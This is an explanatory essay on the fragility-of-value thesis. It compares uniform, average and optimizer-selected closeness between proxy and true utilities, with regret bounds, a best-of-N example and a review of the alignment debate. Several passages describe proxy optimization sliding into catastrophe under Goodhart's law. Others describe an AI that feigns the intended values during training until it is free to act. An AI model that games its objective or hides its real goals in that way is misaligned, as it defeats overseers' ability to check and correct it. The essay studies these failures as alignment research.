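# Which kind of closeness between values matters for the fragility-of-value argument

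## The fragility argument and three meanings of "close"

The fragility of value is the thesis in AI safety that a powerful AI system whose goals match human values closely but not exactly would bring about a future worth almost nothing, not just one slightly worse than the ideal. The idea goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is still a major reason for the belief that alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, leaves very little room for error.

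Yudkowsky's central claim is that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless a goal system that inherits human morals, reliably and in detail, shapes it. The best-known illustration concerns boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. Imagine a mind with nearly the whole of human value except that one desire. It settles on a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Another imagined mind wants the feelings people enjoy but has no interest in whether anything real lies behind them, so it has the sensation of discovery and of love without discovering anything or loving anyone. A third agent makes real discoveries but puts no value on experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits to not knowing whether this last case is possible.)

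The claim is more limited than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky writes that some single changes would destroy all value, but that not every change would. He also doesn't require the future to look human, and would count a galactic civilization of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits as a good outcome. He rejects the objection that any sufficiently clever mind would see endless repetition as pointless, because he thinks the human taste for novelty is a quirk of evolution. In his view, most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was useful to their goals, and then forever exploit the best option they had found.

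In these examples something is missing altogether, but later restatements stretched the thesis to cover values that are present but inexact. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) describes an alien species that gets bored much less easily than humans do and might spend most of its computing power on versions of one peak experience that differ slightly in pixel color. According to Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the broad lesson readers take from Yudkowsky is that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better) tends to end somewhere valueless or horrible. Stated so generally, the thesis applies to any two agents whose values differ a little, including two humans, and implies that each should expect to find the other's optimal future close to worthless.

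Carlsmith does not treat this as established. The best argument Carlsmith has found for it is that two utility functions can agree well on easily reached outcomes but have no connection across the far larger space that an extreme optimizer searches. When and why the connection fails still needs explaining. The original examples are also special, as Katja Grace observed in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), because the written-down values in them leave something out entirely.

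The fragility claim is often made alongside a separate claim that two agents with nearly identical psychologies might come to endorse different values as they reflect. That claim is about how values form, whereas fragility is about what happens when an agent optimizes hard for the values it has, however it got them. Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might settle on the same values after enough thought, even if two slightly different finished value systems would still lead to wildly different futures. Or reflection might lead people to many different value systems, but people with any one of them would find the others' ideal futures perfectly pleasant. The question here is only about fragility, and the answer depends on what "slightly" means.

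### Close in description, or close in scores

"Slightly" can mean a small change in the written specification of the values. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Complexity of value* uses this reading when it compares losing a small part of our values to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Carlsmith quotes a similar remark by Yudkowsky about a 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness whose results get worse rapidly as one mutates it.

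The length of an edit is a poor measure of closeness, though. The short research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of the whole specification is essentially a one-bit change, yet optimizing the result yields the worst possible outcome. It adds that small changes usually have small effects. For example, if the values take the form of a smooth, bowl-shaped penalty with one lowest point, a slight change to the parameters moves that point only a little, and little value is lost. An edit of a given size can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on how it changes the scores that outcomes receive, so it makes more sense to compare the scores directly.

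The *true utility* u(x) is how good outcome x is by the values we want served. The *proxy* û(x), read "u-hat", is the function an AI optimizes instead. Developers may write the proxy by hand or learn it from data, for example by fitting a neural network to people's choices between pairs of answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The operator wants a well-run grid, but the agent maximizes a score that combines the number of outages with results from periodic simulation tests.

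The *error* at an outcome is û(x) − u(x), which is positive where the proxy overrates the outcome. This subtraction makes sense only if both functions share a scale, because doubling every utility changes nobody's preferences. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) therefore put both functions in their simplest model on a scale from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best. *Regret* is the true utility of the best available outcome minus that of the outcome obtained. Even a large error at some outcome causes no regret if it never affects the choice.

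Writing on monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. Applied to proxies, *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the measure. An outcome can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the score overstates how good it is, and a search for high scores finds both kinds of outcome.

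### Three kinds of closeness

The strictest standard is *closeness everywhere*, also called uniform or pointwise closeness. It limits the largest error over all outcomes to some small number ε:

max over all x of |û(x) − u(x)| ≤ ε

The limit applies to every outcome, however strange or unlikely, and a short proof shows that maximizing such a proxy results in regret of at most 2ε. Cross (2026), in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal companion to the paper, accepts that this condition rules out the most severe failures as ε shrinks, but doubts that anyone could guarantee it in practice. Changing the function in one tiny region can drastically change the largest error.

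*Closeness on typical situations* replaces the largest error with an average:

average of |û(x) − u(x)|, with x drawn from D, ≤ ε

Here D is the *reference distribution*, the outcomes seen before any strong optimization, such as the training data or a model's ordinary outputs. Developers can estimate this quantity by sampling from D, comparing the proxy's scores with careful human judgments, and averaging the errors. An outcome that turns up once in a billion samples adds only a billionth of its error to the average.

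*Closeness where the optimizer goes* is also an average, over different outcomes:

average of |û(x) − u(x)|, with x drawn from π, ≤ ε

The distribution π consists of the outcomes that optimizing the proxy selects. If the AI finds the exact maximum and there is only one, π is a single outcome, and only the proxy's error at that outcome matters. Unlike D, π depends on the proxy and on how hard the AI searches. If someone corrects the proxy at the outcome it currently ranks highest, the search moves to another outcome that perhaps nobody has checked.

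Small error under π means that the selected outcome is about as good as its score, but it may not be the best one available, since a proxy that underrates the best outcomes will make the search miss them. For low regret, the selected outcome needs both a small error and a score near the maximum achievable true utility.

A proxy that is close everywhere is also close on typical situations and close where the optimizer goes. Neither of these last two implies the other, as a small example shows.

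### A million options

Suppose an AI must choose among a million options whose true utilities run in even steps from 0 to 1. The proxy is exactly right about 999,999 of them, but it assigns a score of 2 to the worst option, whose true utility is 0.

The mean absolute error is 2 divided by a million, or 0.000002, when every option is equally likely under the reference distribution. The proxy is therefore very accurate on average, but its largest error is 2, twice the range of true utility. An AI that fully maximizes the proxy picks the option with a proxy score of 2 and obtains a true utility of 0, so its regret is 1, the maximum possible.

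Now let the AI search less thoroughly. In *best-of-N*, it draws N options at random from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Assume that it draws with replacement, so the same option can come up twice. As long as the bad option stays out of the sample, the proxy ranks everything correctly and the AI keeps the best of its N draws, which is worth about N/(N + 1) on average. If the bad option does come up, it wins, and the AI gets 0. The chance of never drawing it is (1 − 0.000001)^N. The expected true utility is therefore about

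N/(N + 1) × (1 − 0.000001)^N

| Draws (N) | Chance of missing the bad option | Expected true utility | Mean absolute error of the option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 0.500 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.909 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 2.00 |

Expected utility rises with the number of draws N, peaks near N = 1,000 and then collapses. More draws turn up better options, which reduces the shortfall of about 1/(N + 1) that comes from looking at too few. They also raise the chance of drawing the bad option, which is roughly N in a million while N is small. At a thousand draws, the square root of a million, the shortfall and the risk each lower expected utility by about 0.001. Beyond that point, finding better options can add less than 0.001, while every tenfold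 increase in draws makes the bad option nearly ten times as likely, until it is more likely than not to appear.

The proxy is the same in every row, with an average error of 0.000002 on typical options and a largest error of 2. Only the error on the chosen option, in the last column, grows as the search gets harder.

The damage comes from ranking a terrible option above every good one, more than from the size of the scoring error. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a score of 1.01 for the bad option would give the same expected utilities as a score of 2. If the bad option scored 0.9, it would almost never be chosen from a large sample, and full maximization would find the true best option.

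The opposite case is just as easy to build, with a proxy that assigns 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else. Its mean absolute error is about 0.5, some 250,000 times worse than before, but full maximization picks the best option, so the regret is zero. With a thousand draws this proxy does poorly, because the scores are almost always all tied and a random pick among them is worth about 0.5. With a million draws it yields about 0.82, against 0.37 for the proxy that was right about everything but one option. Which proxy better approximates true utility therefore depends on who searches with it and how hard they search.

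The result does not depend on there being a million options. Cross and colleagues consider any finite world in which people rate some states above others but none as perfect, and a test that limits how often a proxy disagrees with the true values. If the test allows disagreement on even one state, some proxy can pass it and still drive true utility to its minimum under unlimited optimization. The proof uses the same trick of giving the worst state the top score and leaving the other scores unchanged. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the collision disagrees on only one setting in four. They prove a similar result for continuous worlds, where the test allows the proxy to differ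 from the true values by more than a chosen tolerance only on a rare set of situations. However small the tolerance and however rare the set, some proxy passes the test with a narrow spike in its score at the worst state.

These results show only what is possible. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They don't estimate how often training would produce a bad one. The example with a million options is limited in the same way, because the error was placed on the worst option to make the point.

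Marklund and colleagues prove a more general counterpart to the rise and fall in the table. Under their own conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, very capable pursuit of a fixed proxy tends toward catastrophe, and limiting capability to the right level gives outcomes that are valuable as well as safe. But the best N in the example is 1,000 only because the bad option is exactly one in a million, so a developer who did not know that figure could not work out where to stop.

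A developer who tested this proxy on 10,000 randomly drawn options would have a 99% chance of finding no error, and could reasonably report that the AI's values were approximately correct. The report would be accurate about the average error on typical options, but badly wrong about the largest error and about the option a full maximizer would choose. Which of these measures should a claim about "approximately correct values" use?

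## Values that are close in every situation

If "approximately correct" means that the proxy is within ε of true utility at every outcome, an AI that maximizes the proxy achieves almost as much true utility as possible. The proof has three steps and works for any values and any number of outcomes.

### Why the loss is at most 2ε

The outcome with the highest true utility u is x*, and the outcome with the highest proxy score is x̂ ("x-hat"). The AI picks x̂, so its regret is u(x*) − u(x̂).

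1. The proxy underrates the best outcome by at most ε, so û(x*) ≥ u(x*) − ε.
2. No outcome scores higher than the one the AI picks, so û(x̂) ≥ û(x*).
3. The proxy overrates the chosen outcome by at most ε, so u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε.

Putting the steps together, from the last to the first:

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

If the best outcome is worth 1 and ε is 0.01, the AI gets an outcome worth at least 0.98. A more powerful search cannot lower this bound, because step 2 already assumes a perfect search. A weaker search that stops at a score δ below that of x* adds at most δ to the loss.

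No bound smaller than 2ε holds in general. Suppose ε is 0.01. Option A has a true utility of 0.51 and a proxy score of 0.50, while option B has a true utility of 0.4901 and a proxy score of 0.5001, so both errors are exactly 0.01. The AI picks B and loses 0.0199, just short of 2ε. Shrinking B's lead in proxy score can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.02.

### Only two outcomes enter the bound

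The proof uses the error at just two outcomes, the best one and the chosen one. Adding and subtracting their proxy scores splits the regret into three parts:

u(x*) − u(x̂) = [u(x*) − û(x*)] + [û(x*) − û(x̂)] + [û(x̂) − u(x̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best outcome, and the last is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. The middle bracket is never positive, since x̂ has the top score. Therefore

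regret ≤ (underrating of the best outcome) + (overrating of the chosen outcome)

In the example with a million options, the proxy that overrated only the worst option has a bound of 2 and an actual regret of 1. The middle bracket, 1 − 2, accounts for the difference. For the proxy that scored only the best option above 0, the bound is 0. Errors on other outcomes still matter indirectly, because they help determine which outcome the proxy ranks highest.

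Langlois (2018), in *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, derives the same split for policies, meaning rules for choosing an action in each state. The split also works when x* is any benchmark policy, such as what a competent human would do. If the proxy doesn't underrate the human's behavior or overrate the AI's, the AI will be at worst slightly worse than the human. Langlois therefore recommends erring on the low side wherever information is lacking. One could fit the proxy to human demonstrations, let an AI maximize it, lower the scores of whatever the AI did while keeping the human scores up, and repeat. Langlois calls this a very flawed proposal, meant only to show how one might use the bounds. It still suggests focusing on how the proxy scores the AI's behavior, because developers can usually watch what their AI does, whereas nobody has a list of the best possible outcomes.

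Small errors add up over a long sequence of decisions. If the proxy's reward is off by at most ε at each step, the totals over T steps can differ by Tε and the regret can reach 2Tε, which is 20 for a thousand steps and an ε of 0.01. Many models give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each further step. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), a bound that appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With γ at 0.99, the bound is 200ε. The reward at stake also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so if the best policy earns 1 at every step, an ε of 0.01 still reduces the total by at most 2%.

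### How much to value something, and what to value

Langlois illustrates the difference between a ruinous error and a harmless one with states on the number line. The true reward is 1 at state 1 and 0 everywhere else. One proxy puts the whole reward at state 0.999. An AI that maximizes this proxy goes to state 0.999 and gets no true reward. Another proxy gives 0.999 to state 1, 0.001 to state 0.999 and −10 to state 2. An AI that maximizes this one goes to state 1 and gets the full true reward.

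The first proxy's error is 1 at two states, the full range of the reward, although its specification has only one wrong number, off by a tenth of a percent. Someone reading the two specifications might well prefer it for that reason. The second proxy has a larger error, 10 at state 2, so the 2ε bound allows a loss of 20 and is useless here. The two-point inequality correctly bounds the loss at zero. The second proxy chooses the best state, so the 0.001 by which it underrates that state appears in both terms and cancels.

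Langlois concludes that assigning high value to the wrong things is bad, while assigning a somewhat wrong value to the right things is not too bad. This conclusion depends on the right things still scoring highest and on rewards being sparse, with nearly all states worth nothing. If the true reward instead rose gradually to a peak, as in 1 − |s − 1|, then moving the peak to 0.999 would change the score of every state by at most 0.001, and the AI would lose only 0.001. The same shift is ruinous when rewards are sparse, and the largest error in any state's score is then much larger.

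Under this measure, the largest possible loss shrinks in proportion to the distance between two sets of values. So the broad fragility thesis, which says that any distance leads to the loss of nearly everything, is false under this measure. Two people whose utility functions differ by at most 0.01 at every outcome would each rate the other's ideal future at most 0.02 below their own.

Yudkowsky's examples still stand, because they don't involve values that are close in every situation. The mind without boredom gives its top score to endless repetition, which is about as large as an error can be. Someone who uses such examples to defend the fragility thesis has to argue that real proxies are likely to contain errors that large, not just that they are imperfect.

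### What counts as a small error

An ε of 0.01 is meaningful only relative to a scale. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function multiplied by a tiny number is almost equal to its own negative everywhere, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

To fix this, Skalse and colleagues remove differences that don't affect any preference between policies, divide each function by its own size, and then measure the distance. They prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, where regret is a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst policy. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for an earlier measure, EPIC.

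It matters that closeness is measured against what policies can achieve rather than against the largest reward in the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The first gives no reward, and the agent takes a long time to leave it. It leads to a means, which gives a reward of −1, and the means leads to a goal, which gives a large reward M before the agent returns to the start. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the means M/20. This error might arise if a learning algorithm inferred from people's pursuit of the means that they enjoyed it.

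Suppose M is 1,000 and leaving the first state takes a thousand steps on average. Going round the loop then earns a true reward of about 1 per step. The proxy also assigns the loop about 1 per step, but it assigns 50 per step to staying at the means forever. The AI therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. The error of 51 is small compared with the top reward of 1,000, but much larger than the difference of about 2 between the best and worst policies. The 2ε bound still holds, but it is too loose to rule out any policy.

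Even measuring error against the range of achievable outcomes can be misleading. A very bad worst case makes that range so wide that the difference between the best future and an empty universe is only a small fraction of it. Suppose the best future is worth 1, an empty universe 0, and the most horrible future an AI could bring about −99. An error of 1% of the range is then 1, which permits a loss of 2, enough to replace the best future with something worse than an empty universe.

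Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the usual scale, which runs from the worst case to the best case. An agent can fall short of the best case and still leave everyone better off, and the worst case is what a malicious agent would aim for, whereas the usual worry is an indifferent one. They instead measure the degree of catastrophe by how far performance has dropped from *baseline value*, the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, toward *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, a player who has spent years on a city has a high baseline. Filling the map with random blocks would bring it down to roughly orthogonal value, which is a catastrophe for the player but still much better than a map full of whatever the player most detests.

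The fragility thesis predicts a future "worth almost nothing", which resembles orthogonal value more than the worst case. This scale also makes it easier to state how small ε has to be. The AI leaves people no worse off than the baseline, where they don't have it, as long as 2ε is no more than the gap between the best outcome and that baseline. If the best outcome is worth 1, the baseline 0.6 and orthogonal value 0, an error of 0.2 everywhere is tolerable by that standard, but with an error of 0.5 the guarantee no longer rules out losing everything. How small ε has to be therefore depends on how much the AI could improve on the present, which is hard to know in advance.

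### Why sampling cannot establish closeness everywhere

The more serious difficulty is finding out whether a proxy meets the condition. In a comment on Langlois's post, Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, called such bounds very unrealistic for many cases. He found it more plausible that the average error is low over some distribution, such as the plans people might think up, but very high in a few cases where something makes the proxy completely wrong. Another commenter added that the bound assumes a correct model of the system and no adversarial pressure. The proof still holds when there is an adversary, but its premise probably does not, since an adversary would look for the places where the proxy is wrong.

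Testing more samples helps less than one might hope. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a neural network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function with a single input. The network's average error was 0.0028, and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large. The problem becomes far worse with more inputs, because a grid with ten points along each dimension has 10 points in one dimension and a million billion in fifteen.

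The theorem is about ReLU networks, a standard kind of neural network. Any method guaranteed to recover every such network of a given size to within ε at every point needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables and the number of layers. This holds even if the method chooses each sample based on the earlier ones. For 15 input variables, seven layers, modest limits on the network's weights and an accuracy of about 0.001, such a method needs more samples than there are atoms in the universe. If only the average error has to be small, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of input variables.

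This result concerns the hardest function in a very large class, and nobody knows whether human values resemble that function. Berner and colleagues note that extra knowledge can make the problem easy. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is below m. A developer who had good reason to think that the error varies slowly from one outcome to the next could check far fewer points. But that reason would have to come from understanding the values or the training process, because even if every test came back clean, the error could still have a narrow spike between the tested points.

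### Sufficient, but not necessary

The alignment researcher John Wentworth nevertheless treats the condition as a requirement. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, he tells Eli Tyre that a reward model can be a little off but "needs to be approximately-correct everywhere", because he sees Goodhart's law as a problem of generalization. He allows that, depending on the environment and the AI's abilities, the model can be further off in places that both it and the true values rate very low. The two-point inequality explains why. If a terrible outcome scores 0.3 when it should score 0, an AI that can reach a score of 0.9 will never choose it. Tyre doubts that the requirement is literally true, since errors in situations that almost never arise should hardly matter. But he accepts it as a rule of thumb, because nobody can predict what situations a very capable AI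 will encounter.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that the requirement isn't quite true even for unlimited optimization. Kwa writes the proxy as true utility plus an error. If very high utility is easier to find than very high error, selecting ever harder for a high sum can produce unlimited true utility despite unlimited errors. That depends on how quickly extreme values of each become rare, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also examines. A critic answered that writing the proxy as a sum assumes it still contains true utility far from the training data, where the two might be unrelated. Kwa agreed that treating utility and error as statistically independent is an extremely strong assumption, but defended the sum as natural where the proxy misses some component of true utility or contains an extra one.

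Kwa is right on the logical point, which doesn't depend on independence. The proxy that scored only the best of a million options above 0 is a counterexample to the requirement. Regret is at most 2ε if the proxy underrates the best outcome by no more than ε and overrates by no more than ε every outcome to which it gives a score at least as high as the best one's. These outcomes may be a tiny fraction of the total, so the condition is much weaker than closeness everywhere. But it is not obviously easier to check, because a developer would have to know which outcomes they are, and ordinary samples may contain none of them.

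## The critics' case: values that are close in ordinary situations

Critics of the fragility argument give more weight to how close values are in ordinary situations. Developers train modern AI systems by fitting a function to a huge number of examples, rather than by writing a list of human values that might omit one. The fitted function is usually close to the one that generated the examples when tested on new examples of the same kind. The critics expect the remaining errors to be small, and they don't think anyone has shown that small errors of this sort lead to disaster.

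### Faces and noses

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made this case in her 2019 essay. She compared leaving consciousness out of a description of a good future to forgetting to say that faces have nostrils, which a person listing features from memory could easily do. A machine learning system that has seen many faces also has an imperfect idea of them, but its idea would usually still be very face-like. She guessed that learned values would be wrong in this milder way and would destroy far less than values people write down.

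Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that by Yudkowsky's reasoning human faces could also be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet a website that shows computer-generated portraits of nonexistent people almost never produces a blatantly misshapen one. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo, but supposes that developers could make such cases very rare. In her view, Yudkowsky showed that value does not survive losing one of its components entirely, which implies little about smaller changes.

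Grace uses d for the distance between the values people train for and the values the AI ends up with. Having a limited number of training examples makes d larger, and more data reduces that part of the distance. Training might also accidentally produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act. Its real goals could be almost anything, so d would probably be unacceptably large. Grace finds it plausible that d is very small if developers avoid creating such an AI, so her argument covers only systems that have taken on the values they were taught.

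Grace's argument suggests that d may only need to be about as small as the differences between people's values. People probably disagree somewhat even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a region rather than a single point, and one person might end up in different parts of that region depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside it would be no worse for you, on average, than a future decided by other people. If people also learn their values from examples, the differences among them come from much the same process as the AI's errors and might be about as large. Grace also cannot think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic, and doubts it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice or gave satisfaction a little more weight relative to joy.

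The comparison with other people is a weak standard, since Grace concedes that a future built on someone else's values might be a huge loss by your own. People have also pursued their differing values with limited and roughly similar powers, so their coexistence is weak evidence about what any of them would do with the power to search through all possible futures. The 2019 essay partly allows for this when it discusses whether people could correct an AI's values faster than its influence grew.

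### What language models know about right and wrong

By 2023 the critics could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example more relevant to values than faces were. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that writers at MIRI used to expect two separate difficulties. One was specifying an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the other was making an AI care about maximizing it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had expected.

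His evidence about the older expectations includes a story by Yudkowsky in which you wish for your mother to be far from the center of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

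Barnett thinks it matters that anyone can read these answers. If an AI understood human values perfectly but lied about them or stayed silent, people couldn't use its understanding as a specification. But if people can ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's, they have a function they could in principle give to an optimizer. Barnett considers a stricter standard unreasonable, because Yudkowsky's story about wishes concerned judgments that an ordinary person's brain already contains.

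Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy. He goes a little further in a later statement in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he allows that GPT-4's apparent ethics might be fake but finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of machine learning models do. He adds that this does not immediately show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align.

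### An average that developers can measure

Grace looks at typical portraits, and Barnett looks at answers to typical questions. Both therefore rely on closeness in typical situations, using a reference distribution D that resembles the training data. A major advantage of this measure is that developers can estimate it from samples and calculate how far off the estimate might be.

Suppose that the proxy û and the true utility u both run from 0 to 1. A developer draws n new situations independently from D, has careful people score them, and finds that the proxy's scores differ from theirs by m on average. If the people's scores are correct, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

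average error over D ≤ m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 samples and a δ of 0.01, the square root is about 0.015. If the measured average is 0.02, the developer can be 99% confident that the true average is below about 0.035. A million samples would reduce the margin to 0.0015. The margin doesn't depend on the number of possible situations or the complexity of the values, so checking a proxy for all of human ethics takes no more samples than checking one for a simple game. But the number of samples needed to guarantee closeness everywhere can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

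A similar calculation gives an upper bound on how often serious errors occur. If their true frequency is p, the chance that n samples contain none is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.01 when p is about 4.6/n. So if 10,000 tests turn up no serious errors, we can again be 99% confident that the frequency is below roughly one in 2,200.

The guarantee is useful for an AI that makes ordinary choices. If the AI picks the higher-scoring of two options, each drawn from D, it loses at most the sum of the errors on the two options. Its average loss is therefore at most twice the average error, or 0.07 with the figures above. The guarantee weakens as the AI chooses from more options, because it then selects unusual outcomes more often than they occur in D.

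All this assumes that the people who score the samples are right. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has pointed to this as a flaw in the comparison with faces, since people are nearly perfect at recognizing a face but not at recognizing a good future or a plan that would lead to one. If h(x) is the human score for situation x, then

average |û − u| ≤ average |û − h| + average |h − u|

Sampling measures only the first term on the right. If the proxy differs from the judges by 0.01 on average and the judges differ from the truth by 0.05, the proxy's error may be as large as 0.06, and more samples can't bring that limit below 0.05. The second term also depends on which values u stands for. It may be small if u stands for the values people express when asked today, but if u stands for the values they would hold after much longer reflection, nobody has correct scores to compare with the judges' scores.

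### Predicting a judgment and supplying a target

In response to Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which answers people would approve of. He said the hard part is getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that having them in its predictive model is not enough. He compared the predictive model to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but are not the main problem.

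Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argues that the two might differ because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably also reason badly about chemistry, so training on almost any subject tends to correct it. He then imagines developers who want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. By accident, they get one that wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that. It behaves just as they hoped, so nothing in its training selects against it.

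A commenter objected that developers decide what training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward the right conduct, training penalizes a wrong preference as much as a false belief. The feedback can also become more detailed as the AI improves, so that an AI that has learned never to lie, for example, loses points in the rare cases where it ought to lie. This is a good answer for preferences that affect behavior during training, but it doesn't help with the AI that secretly wants digits of pi, because that AI makes no mistakes for training to penalize. It is much like the pretender that Grace set aside.

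The objection about closeness applies even to an AI that sincerely adopts the learned function. Training rewards a predictor for accuracy on situations from D, but a target for optimization has to be accurate on the outcomes the optimizer selects, which may be very different. In his exchange with Barnett, Soares denied that ordinary humans can pick out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for, at least directly and in a format suitable for a superintelligent optimizer. If he is right, a model that judges outcomes as well as an average person does not yet give us a safe target. Soares allowed that sufficiently careful humans could manage it by indirect methods. When Barnett asked for something humans could do that models would still be unable to do by 2028, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not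 expect upcoming models to see that naming the right goal directly is hard and to suggest an indirect method, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially.

### Can a good predictor serve as the target?

The critics' most direct reply is that anyone with a good predictor can use it as the target. A few lines of code could prompt the model to rate how good an outcome is and pass the rating to the optimizer. Developers already do something similar when they build a *reward model*, a network that scores an AI's outputs. They start from a pretrained language model, so the reward model begins with everything that model has learned.

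In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one opponent noted that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve the problem. The critics called this a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside the AI could use everything the AI knows. That resolves the problems of speed and missing context, but the comparison leaves open whether the model's judgments stay accurate on outcomes unlike any that people have judged.

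Yudkowsky would not use a model's predictions of what humans say about morality to direct a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world, which he says are missing from the training data because humans don't hold them as values. A commenter replied that people do write about these ideas, so a language model can learn them too.

A further reply is that the learned values need not stay fixed. In the comments on Grace's 2019 essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted that freezing an AI's learned values while greatly increasing its abilities was reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected the AI to keep learning about values as it became more capable. He stressed that this was a prediction, not a guarantee. Wentworth answered that an argument nobody can verify is useless for safety, and compared it to building the world's largest bridge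 based on the records of smaller bridges, without running a simulation first. The sampling bound lets a developer verify the learned values for situations like those in D, but the developer has to extrapolate to any others.

The AI might also stay among familiar situations. An image generator draws from pictures that are plausible given its training, rather than searching every possible picture for the one with the highest score. A second model can steer it toward pictures that fit a request. Some defenders of Grace's analogy think an AI could plan in the same way, by drawing plausible plans and favoring those that a learned scoring model rates highly. Its choices would then resemble D, where the average error is informative. Opponents reply that the plans would be worse, because the AI could not propose anything very different from what people have done before, and many good futures may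 look strange to us now. How serious this limitation is depends on how unusual the plans have to be. An AI that only had to plan deliveries or write software might lose little.

### The highest-scoring face

Soares replied that he would take the face argument seriously when the supposedly most face-like image looks human. A model that generates typical faces has not passed that test, because the test requires an extreme image, and what counts as extreme depends on the score being maximized.

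One defender took the score to be the probability of the generator's input. Some generators, such as StyleGAN2, turn a list of random numbers into a picture, and the most probable list is all zeros. StyleGAN2 turns that list into a normal face. But the most probable input does not necessarily produce the most probable picture.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images that are most probable under a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. They stopped partway and steered the remaining steps toward the most probable finished image, using an approximation because the exact calculation takes too much computation. The results almost always had a higher likelihood than the model's ordinary outputs, but they did not look like photographs. Steering from a very noisy stage tended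 to give a blank image, from a moderately noisy one a cartoon, and from a nearly finished one a blurry picture. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring alone raised an image's likelihood, and on a dataset of face photographs the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

Karczewski and colleagues note that earlier researchers thought some diffusion models succeeded because they avoided images of very low likelihood. So higher likelihood goes with better pictures up to a point, after which the pictures get worse.

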